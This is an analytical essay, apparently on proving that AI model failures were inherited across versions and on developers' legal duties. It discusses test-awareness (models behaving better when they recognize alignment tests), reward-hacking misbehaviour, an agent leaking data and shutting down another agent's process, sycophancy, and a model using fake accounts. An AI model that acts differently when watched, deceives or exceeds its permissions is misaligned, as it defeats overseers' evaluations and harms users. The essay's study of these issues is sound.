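### When a model recognizes the test

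The newer Claude models misbehaved much less than Mythos 5, but they wrote much more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

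Volkswagen deliberately programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run the engine more cleanly during them, so the results were a poor guide to pollution on the road. A language model may also learn to behave differently in tests, without anyone intending it.

Suppose the old chatbot never recognizes the dosing test and fails in 30 of 1,000 test conversations. The new one recognizes the test 90% of the time and is always careful when it does, but otherwise fails at the old rate. It would fail in about 3 of 1,000. The developer would see a tenfold improvement, but users would get as many dangerous answers as before because their conversations aren't tests.

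A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't always change the result. Kaplan rated how much each question looked like a test and found essentially no connection between these ratings and how much the models' answers changed after harmful training. The models were small, however, so the result may not apply to the largest ones.

A model may also behave worse because it thinks its situation isn't real. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning in 89% of runs, so its 32% attack rate might overstate what it would do on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had wrongly described a real person as simulated during the July incident, so a developer shouldn't dismiss a failure just because the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

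The developer should at least count how often a model mentions being tested and report the failure rate with and without those runs. This count can miss runs in which the model recognized the test but didn't mention it. Mythos 5 raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. Building tests from real conversations and checking the results against failures found in ordinary use should help.

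### Other reasons a model can pass

If the developer trains version 3 on the same conversations it uses for testing, a good score may show only that the model learned those conversations. Similarly, a model can learn to do well on one style of question without improving elsewhere. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Hidden test cases therefore need to differ from the training data in format as well as wording.

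A patch may recognize only known wording. A filter that looks for the names of 30 common medicines would do well on a test about those medicines, but it could still miss a brand name, a misspelling or "the little blue ones my doctor gave me". The testers should write some new cases after the patch is finished, without knowing how the patch works.

Developers usually have another model grade the replies, because reading thousands of long conversations by hand is slow. In one check, Kaplan's grader passed every safe medical answer but caught only 77% of the harmful ones. A grader that misses the same share of failures in both versions can still be good enough for comparing them. But if the developer changes the grader between versions, the new version can look safer when it isn't. Suppose both versions give 30 unsafe answers in 1,000, and the old grader catches them all while the new one catches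 three in five. The count falls from 30 to 18, although the new version is no safer. The developer should save the old replies and run the new grader on them too.

**Different settings.** *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions database code from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a safety check the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change to the service may be the cause, though ordinary randomness could also explain a single failure. The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers can matter much more. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked it 240 new medical questions. It gave harmful answers to 2% of them with reasoning switched on and 42% with reasoning switched off. Companies often shorten or turn off reasoning to save money, so a developer that tests only with full reasoning could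 miss most of the failures its customers will see.

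## Showing that a later version inherited the failure

A good test might show that version 3 recommends unsafe doses late in long conversations, as version 1 did. That test wouldn't show whether version 3 inherited the failure or developed it independently.

### When the cause matters in law

The man doesn't have to know the cause of the failure to show that the developer was on notice. Three complaints about overdoses gave the developer a reason to check any successor for the same failure, whatever its cause. It could even help him a little if the failure arose independently in the later version, because a failure that arises twice from separate causes is evidently easy to produce.

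The plaintiff can rely on tests of version 3 alone to prove a defect. He needs to link the versions, as Allstate's expert linked the Jaguars, only if he wants the jury to treat the version 1 incidents as proof that version 3 was dangerous.

What he has to prove about causation depends on what he says the developer did wrong. If he says the developer carelessly released version 3 without testing long conversations, he has to show that testing would have exposed the failure and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the release. The origin of the failure hardly matters in that case. If he says the developer carelessly reused a faulty reward signal, he has to show that this signal led to the bad advice, which means proving inheritance. His lawyers would probably argue both, and rely on the missing tests if they couldn't prove inheritance.

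### Five ways to inherit a failure

| What the developer carried over | How it could pass on the dosing failure | Record that would reveal it | Experiment that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version 3 starts as a copy of an older model and keeps its habits | Training log naming the starting weights | Run the dosing test on the starting weights |
| Training data | The same careless advice goes into both versions | Dated list of datasets | Retrain without the suspect data |
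| Reward signal | It gives high scores to confident answers, including wrong ones | Version of each reward signal and the raters' instructions | Score matched pairs of safe and unsafe replies |
| Examples written by an older model | Version 3 learns to imitate version 2's replies | Label on each example naming the model that wrote it | Train one copy on these examples and another on examples from elsewhere |
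| An older model used as grader | It gives good marks to replies like its own | Name and version of every grader | Have a pharmacist regrade a sample |

Weights are the easiest to check, because a developer knows which ones it started from. But version 3 could start from version 2's weights, stop failing during training and then start again. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, and running the dosing test on those copies would help show whether this happened. If they all fail, version 3 probably inherited the problem through its weights. If the early copies pass and the later ones fail, something in the new training introduced the problem, although that could be a reused reward signal or reused data.

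A grader's marks often serve as the reward in training, so a grader and a reward signal can be hard to tell apart. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that models acting as judges favoured "student" models trained on text from models related to the judges. On the paper's measure, this bias averaged 19.3% when the model that wrote the training text descended from the judge and used the same instructions, and 8.9% when the two models merely belonged to the same series. An old model used as a grader could therefore pass on a habit during training and then fail to flag it during testing.

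In the invented register, version 3 came from a new pretraining run but reused the fine-tuning examples and the reward signal. That would rule out inherited weights as the cause of the failure and leave the examples and the reward signal as the obvious candidates.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why the company's models kept bringing up goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The habit was harmless, but the paper is the most detailed public account of a habit passing between model versions.

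After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, but the habit then grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

The 175% rise is good evidence that something changed around the launch, but weak evidence of a cause. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rate, and users may have asked for more fantasy stories that month.

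The second investigation found that the creatures appeared mostly in one setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for the "Nerdy" one told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. This is strong evidence about where to look, but it doesn't show that training was responsible, since the prompt encouraged playfulness and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may like talking about goblins.

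OpenAI then compared training replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no effect on the score, that figure would be about half. This is the best single piece of evidence in the account, because OpenAI examined part of the training process directly and held the task constant.

 

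The weakness is that replies with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could check this by swapping "goblin" for a duller word in otherwise identical replies and scoring them again. The account doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the differences.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. The evidence for this is moderate, because some other part of training that encouraged goblins everywhere would produce the same pattern. In ordinary use, goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky and 265% in Friendly, but fell in Efficient and Professional, according to PC Gamer's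 *Where the goblins came from*.

GPT-5.5 provides the closest evidence of inheritance. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI searched the example conversations used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many that contained the words. It explains this as a loop in which the reward encourages the habit, the model writes replies that show it, and some of those replies become training examples. This is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't give a count or report tracing the examples back to replies that the Nerdy reward had favoured, so some may have been ordinary fantasy stories.

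Each piece of evidence could be explained another way, but explaining all of them would take several coincidences, so OpenAI's account is probably right. It doesn't report a retraining experiment, which would be the most direct test. OpenAI did remove the reward signal and filter creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the company instead told the model, in the system prompt for its coding tool Codex, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

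OpenAI could test whether GPT-5.5 got its habit of talking about goblins from the creature examples by training four copies of a model from the same starting point. One would get both the old reward signal and the examples, one only the reward signal, one only the examples, and one neither. If the copies with the examples talked about goblins and the other two didn't, the examples probably caused GPT-5.5's habit. If all four did, that explanation would be wrong or incomplete. Training each copy several times with different random settings would show how much of the difference was luck.

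### Habits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering out creature words may not keep a later model from inheriting the habit, because a model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues found this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded the 23–38% of sequences that failed a format check. After training on 10,000 of the rest, a "student" model also came to prefer owls.

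*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a preference survives a long line of models. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences it generated. They used that copy's numbers to train another, and continued for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The untreated model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The researchers ran three such lines and picked two of the starting models partly because more of their output passed the filter, so other lines might lose the preference sooner.

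Without the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. But their internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the original owl-loving model. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to an untreated copy made that copy mention owls, even without the system prompt. A developer that ran its regression test only without the prompt would have recorded the habit as gone.

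Subliminal learning usually depends on a shared starting model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain that the student learns the shift in internal activity that a preference produced in the teacher. Different models represent ideas differently, so the same shift doesn't mean the same thing in another model. The researchers compared Qwen with OLMo, an open model from another developer, and found that OLMo's own shift for a preference made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written under the same preference.

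The effect may also depend on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model's weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect when they used LoRA, but not when they trained all of the model's weights. The size of the add-on also mattered. In one setting, a model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when they tested the same model without the system prompt used in training. They consider the effect too fragile to be a reliable way of passing on behaviour. However, Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works.

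A model can also pass on a preference through ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models picked up a preference for dolphins from a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of other text. The preference rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. The paper suggests recording where training data came from and testing the model that wrote it, since inspecting the data isn't enough. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that can detect and block this kind of transfer without hurting the student's performance on its task, at least for preferences the researchers had planted.

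Some habits pass between unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used pairs of better and worse replies selected to subtly favour flattery or misaligned behaviour. Training on these pairs increased the favoured trait in several different models.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) studied something closer to what a developer might do. Dixit trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on about 1,000 examples of an AI agent at work, generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the examples included harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit then tested the trained model in a scenario where it could leak confidential information.

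| Training examples | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Public dataset of agents using tools | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| With harmful actions, written by Gemini | 24.9% |
| The same, after removing the harmful actions | 24.6% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. However, the leaks came from a single test prompt, and blackmail rates in a related test stayed below 3% throughout. It's therefore unclear how far the result extends.

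In the dosing case, subliminal learning from number-like data is an unlikely explanation, because version 3 came from a new pretraining run and so doesn't share a starting model with version 2. It is much more likely that some of the reused examples contained careless advice in plain words. Dixit's result still gives the developer a reason not to assume that deleting the worst examples solved the problem.

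### Why unrelated models fail alike

The developer will say that version 3 would have given bad advice on doses anyway, because all chatbots learn from much the same web pages and their makers use similar methods. There is good evidence that models from different companies make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On a second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies.

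On the second set of questions, having the same developer raised agreement by only about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture by about 8. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

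The studies show that finding the same mistake in versions 1 and 3 is weak evidence of inheritance, but neither proves that shared web data is the reason models make the same mistakes. Models may also agree because some questions have a tempting wrong answer, or because companies train on text from one another's models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

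The man's expert should therefore run the dosing test on rival chatbots too. If they fail about as often and in the same way, a cause common to the industry becomes more likely. If they almost never fail, the cause is probably specific to this developer. Unusual errors that appear in both versions also help. If versions 1 and 3 both give a made-up rule that people over 80 kilograms can double the dose, and no rival does, the error probably has a shared source.

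A developer that blames the whole industry for a failure, as OpenAI did in its reply to California, makes the failure look more foreseeable. This defense may defeat a claim about the old reward signal but strengthen the claim about missing tests.

### Looking for the cause inside the models

Researchers can also compare the internal activity of two models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a tool to break this activity into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one idea, and to sort them into those the models share and those only one has. When they compared Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's views. Turning that feature up or down changed how much Qwen censored itself. The tool works on models with different designs, which is useful because a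 new version's design often differs from its predecessor's.

An expert could look for a feature that is active when both versions recommend an overdose, then turn it down in each and see whether the advice improves. Improvement in both would suggest that the failure works in a similar way in each, but it wouldn't prove inheritance, because unrelated models can have similar features. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction associated with flattery in Llama, translated it for Qwen, and produced much the same flattery there. Their tool also reports some differences that aren't real.

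Simpler methods may find what changed between versions nearly as well as more complex ones. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the differences between two models' replies, and this performed about as well as a method that uses internal features.

Another approach is to start with a bad answer and look for the training examples that led to it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) proposes a way to do this and explains that earlier methods work poorly on large models because each example has a tiny effect spread across billions of weights. A method like this can produce a list of possible causes, but the developer would still have to remove those examples and retrain the model to confirm that they were responsible.

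In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this kind of retraining from scratch to test whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it behave badly. They trained one fairly small model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. On questions that offered a choice between a good and a bad action, the first model chose the bad action 45% of the time and the second 31%. The discussion of AI therefore explained only part of the problem. When they instead added stories of AI behaving well, the rate fell to 9%.

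Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. That is affordable for a company but expensive for an injured man, and retraining a leading model would cost far more. The developer could repeat only the last stages of training or use a smaller model, though either could give a different result from fully retraining the original model. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model given extra stories of bad AI behaved worst at first, but it behaved better than the ordinary model after both received the same further training.

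### A ladder of evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence of inheritance to the strongest.

| Evidence | In the dosing case | What could still explain it | In the goblin case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Both versions recommend overdoses | Almost anything | Yes |
| Same trigger and odd details, rare in rival models | Both fail in long conversations and invent the same rule | Coincidence, or a source that rivals didn't use | Partly; OpenAI published no comparison with rivals |
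| A shared component | Version 3 reused the old reward signal | The component may be harmless | Partly; the examples contained the words, but their origin is unclear |
| The component favours the failure | The reward signal scores confident overdoses above careful answers | The effect may be too weak to matter | Yes, in 76.2% of datasets |
| The failure grows as training uses the component | Unsafe answers rise once training with the old reward signal begins | Something else changed at the same time | Yes, with and without the Nerdy prompt |
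| Removing the component removes the failure | A copy trained without the old reward signal gives safe doses, and an otherwise identical copy with it doesn't | The result may not hold for the full-size model | Not reported |

In a civil case the man has to show only that his account is more likely than not, so he doesn't need to reach the bottom row. An expert who could prove that version 3 reused a reward signal that favours overdoses would have a respectable argument. If removing that signal cut the unsafe answers from 31 in 2,000 to 12, the signal would be one cause among several, and the two sides would argue about whether it was a substantial factor in his injury.

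The developer can use the same experiment. If it retrains version 3 without the old examples or reward signal and the failure remains, that is strong evidence that the failure recurred independently. As in any dosing test, the developer should count refusals separately.

### What an outsider can establish

Without training records, an outsider can usually show persistence and sometimes a family connection, but rarely the cause.

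Even showing that a failure persisted takes some care, because a model can change while its name stays the same. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a less repetitive version under the same name. An outsider should therefore record the date of every test and save the replies.

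Testers can also miss a failure by asking the wrong questions. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of attempts, made just before OpenAI explained the goblins, to get GPT models to mention them. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. The paper cites results like this as evidence against a cause in reward training, but OpenAI reported that reward training was the cause. Meanwhile Arena, a website where people try out different models, had plotted the use of creature words across thousands of ordinary conversations and could see the rise that the test prompts had missed.

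Companies sometimes disclose that their models are related. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share an underlying model. A failure found in one is therefore a good reason to test the other, though their safeguards differ. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* is vaguer. It states that the company trained the two models "with similar methods as GPT-6 Astra", which leaves open whether they share weights, data or a reward signal with Astra.

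If a company publishes its models' weights, outsiders can test whether the models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) measures whether two sets of weights are more alike than separate training would produce, and it confirmed that a leaked model from the French company Mistral came from Meta's Llama 2. For models that outsiders can only prompt, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether two models' replies to many varied prompts agree more than those of unrelated models.

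*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) looks for traces of the order of the older model's training data. This requires some of the developer's records, but the paper suggests a compromise: the developer discloses only part of them, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A court could require something similar if a developer objected to handing over all its training data.

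These tests mostly detect reused weights. They would probably miss a reward signal carried over to a new pretraining run, which is the main suspected cause in the dosing case. The man needs discovery to find that. He should ask for the reward signal itself as well as the documents about it, so his expert can use it to score safe and unsafe replies. If the developer didn't record which examples and reward signals went into version 3, he will struggle to prove inheritance, but the developer will find it just as hard to prove that the failure arose independently.

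## What to do when a known failure returns

In the invented register, the developer found 31 unsafe answers in October, before anyone outside the company had used version 3. Even without knowing whether version 3 inherited the failure, the developer can retrain the model, add a safeguard, restrict how people use the chatbot, warn users, or keep delaying the release. If version 3 were already public, the developer could also withdraw it.

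### The options

Retraining is the only option that changes the model's tendency to fail, so it also protects people who use the model through another company's app. But it takes time, and it often makes a failure rarer without ending it. A model trained heavily on careful answers may start refusing to discuss medicines at all. If the engineers add careful examples but keep the old reward signal, the original failure may return in version 4.

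A safeguard such as the dose checker is usually quicker, and the developer can keep it for version 4 even if the weights change. But the checker has to recognize a dose before it can check it, and it may miss "take a couple more if you're still awake" because the sentence names no medicine. Adding a line to the system prompt is even quicker, but it is a stopgap, like the instruction about goblins that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5.

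Restricting use works well when the developer knows the trigger. Version 3 gives good advice in short conversations, so in long ones it could decline questions about doses and offer to start a new chat. Refusing every question about medicines would do much more harm, because someone who has just taken too many tablets at 3 a.m. needs an answer and may find a worse one elsewhere.

The company can post a warning the same day, at almost no cost. A useful one would tell users that the chatbot has recommended unsafe doses in long conversations and that they should check the packet. It might not help a tired man who has come to trust the chatbot after talking to it for half the night. A warning also doesn't excuse a company from fixing what it reasonably could. The American Law Institute takes that view in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of US law that many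 courts follow.

The case for delay is strong here because users still have version 2, which gave no unsafe answers in 2,000 test conversations. It would be weaker if version 3 were much better at, say, recognizing suicidal users. But delay alone doesn't fix the model, and a company worried about its competitors may release it unchanged six weeks later.

A developer can withdraw a version and return everyone to the previous one within a day or so, if it has kept that one available. But the older version may have the same failure at a lower rate, and users may object. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that it soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

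For version 3, the developer should probably keep the hold, build the dose checker and rerun the 2,000 conversations on the whole product. If the product passes, the developer can release version 3 and then train version 4 without the suspect reward signal.

### How knowledge changes what reasonable care requires

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board, and sank. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on the barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under this test, a party is careless if it skips a precaution for which B is less than P × L.

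Suppose people have 2 million long conversations about medicines with version 3 each year. One in 100,000 leads to a serious injury, and each injury costs $2 million. The expected loss per year is

2,000,000 × 1/100,000 × $2 million = 20 × $2 million = $40 million.

A $10 million fix that halves the rate is worth making because it would prevent ten injuries, or $20 million of loss, in the first year. These figures are invented but compatible with the October test. At that test's rate of 31 unsafe answers in 2,000 conversations, users would get about 31,000 unsafe answers a year, but most people would check the packet or ignore the advice.

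Knowing about a failure changes P, because the jury asks what probability of injury a reasonable developer would have estimated at the time. The legal standard is still reasonable care. Before the first complaint, a reasonable estimate might have been one injury in 10 million conversations, for an expected loss of $400,000 a year. Nobody would expect a company to spend $10 million to halve that loss. After three complaints and the October test, a reasonable estimate is high enough that the same fix is clearly worth the money.

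By the same arithmetic, a developer should look for failures it doesn't yet know about. Suppose it thinks there is only a 5% chance that the true rate is as high as one in 100,000. At that rate, the $10 million fix would save $20 million, a net gain of $10 million. A test that would reveal the problem is therefore worth about $500,000, and running a few thousand simulated conversations should cost much less.

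The result also depends on how long the fix lasts. If the developer will replace version 3 after six months and the fix won't carry over, the fix saves $10 million, exactly what it costs. A dose checker that also works on versions 4 and 5 is worth more.

The precautions a developer has already taken also matter. Suppose a $1 million dose checker would prevent 90% of the injuries, reducing the expected loss to $4 million. Spending another $10 million to halve that loss would save only $2 million, so a developer that had built the checker could reasonably skip the larger fix.

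### Objections to putting a price on harm

Hand admitted two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), that the burden was the only one of his three factors anyone could ever measure, and often not even that. For the dosing failure, P is a guess based on a test with simulated users. If the true rate were one injury in a million conversations, the fix would save only $2 million a year and would fail Hand's test. The developer usually chooses the estimate and has a reason to choose a low one. The formula is even less useful for a harm such as a model helping to start an epidemic, because nobody has a good estimate of P or L.

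It also counts a dollar of the developer's costs the same as a dollar of a user's injury. If the company skips the fix, it keeps the $10 million, while the man suffers a lasting injury he never agreed to risk.

Jurors may also find the calculation repellent. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court upheld punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. There was evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and that they put off fixes costing a few dollars a car. The jury had awarded $125 million, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. In experiments that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors punished a carmaker more harshly if it had weighed the cost of a fix against the lives it would save, and putting a higher value on each life did not reduce the punishment.

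Developers can still use the formula, but a result in favor of a fix is stronger evidence than a result against one. If a fix is worth making even on cautious estimates, a developer has little excuse for skipping it. A result against the fix is only weak evidence that doing nothing is acceptable, because a small change in P could reverse the result. The calculation should also include the good answers users would lose, which can be a legitimate reason to reject a fix.

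### When ignoring a known danger supports punitive damages

Ford's managers knew of the danger and had cheap ways to reduce it, but delayed using them to save money. An executive who released version 3 to meet a deadline, knowing that a $1 million checker would stop most of the unsafe answers, would be doing much the same. Juries can punish such conduct severely, as the $200 million punitive award against Tesla suggests, though Tesla has appealed.

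In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court told courts reviewing punitive awards to consider whether the conduct "involved repeated actions or was an isolated incident". This factor concerns the company's conduct, not how often the model failed. If executives waive the same open entry at three releases in a row, a plaintiff can call that repeated misconduct. That argument would be much harder to make if they had tried a serious fix each time.

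An executive might also sign a waiver because version 3 is much better with suicidal users, and block questions about doses in long conversations in the meantime. A jury might still find this careless, but it would have much more trouble finding that the executive deliberately ignored the danger.

### The duty to warn after sale

Under section 10 of the Restatement, a company must warn people about a danger after selling them a product if a reasonable seller would. Four conditions have to hold:

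- The company knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people who need the warning and can assume they don't know about the risk.
- It can reach them with a warning that they can act on.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

States differ on what a manufacturer must do about a defect it discovers after sale. Illinois generally imposes no duty to warn about a defect that the manufacturer first discovers after the product has left its control. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller must recall a product only if the government orders a recall or the seller starts one voluntarily. California lets a jury decide whether a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or retrofitted the product.

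These rules suit a product like a lawnmower, whose maker sells it once and may not be able to find the buyer later. A company that hosts its own chatbot can notify every user the same day, so it will usually meet the conditions about finding and reaching people. Disputes will then be about how serious the risk is and what the company should have known.

Because the developer can also change the chatbot, a duty only to warn looks too weak. A court could treat each conversation as a new supply of the product, in which case the ordinary duty of care would apply every day and the rule for old sales would hardly matter. That would fit Judge Bloom's footnote about Tesla's software updates, but no court appears to have settled the question for a chatbot. The traditional rule still works fairly well for published weights and for old versions built into other companies' software. The developer can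 often warn those companies even if it can't reach their users.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within a week. With the update, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the company's pre-release tests did not cover sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who tried the update by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

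OpenAI released the model because formal tests generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than its testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery, since people often like being flattered.

The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

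OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, which is very fast compared with a car recall.

The restored version wasn't necessarily safe. Adam Raine died before the update came out, and the legal magazine Lawdragon (2026) notes that the rollback came less than three weeks after his death. If his parents' allegations are true, an earlier version of GPT-4o already had a serious problem that withdrawing the update wouldn't have fixed.

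OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems, including those involving personality and deception. It said it would do so based on testers' impressions, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to publish known limitations even for small updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

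In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early measurements of real use, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, though OpenAI evaluated its own model. The overfamiliarity that users disliked in GPT-5.1 in November 2025 isn't quite the same failure, but it is similar enough that a register should link the two.

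It's hard to say whether OpenAI was careless in April. A vague feeling among a few testers is poor notice of any specific danger, but the company already knew sycophancy was a risk and had no release test for it. A short delay to write one would have been a small burden compared with the risk to the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI would have a much weaker defense if it did the same thing now. The rollback gave it actual notice of this kind of failure, and it has publicly described the precaution it should have taken. Rule 407 wouldn't exclude evidence of the new tests from a lawsuit over a later injury.

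### Incident reporting laws

None of the laws below requires a developer to report that a failure has come back. The table shows the laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
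| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred; the same 24-hour rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; applies to companies that signed it | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

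**California.** SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
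- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

One man's overdose after bad advice doesn't seem to fit any of these. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover the Hugging Face attack either. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

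*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards on 18 November. Stricter rules may be coming, so developers should check for changes to the reporting rules too.

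An incident report to California has to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the developer to mention earlier incidents. It also requires a new transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, but that report doesn't have to list known failures.

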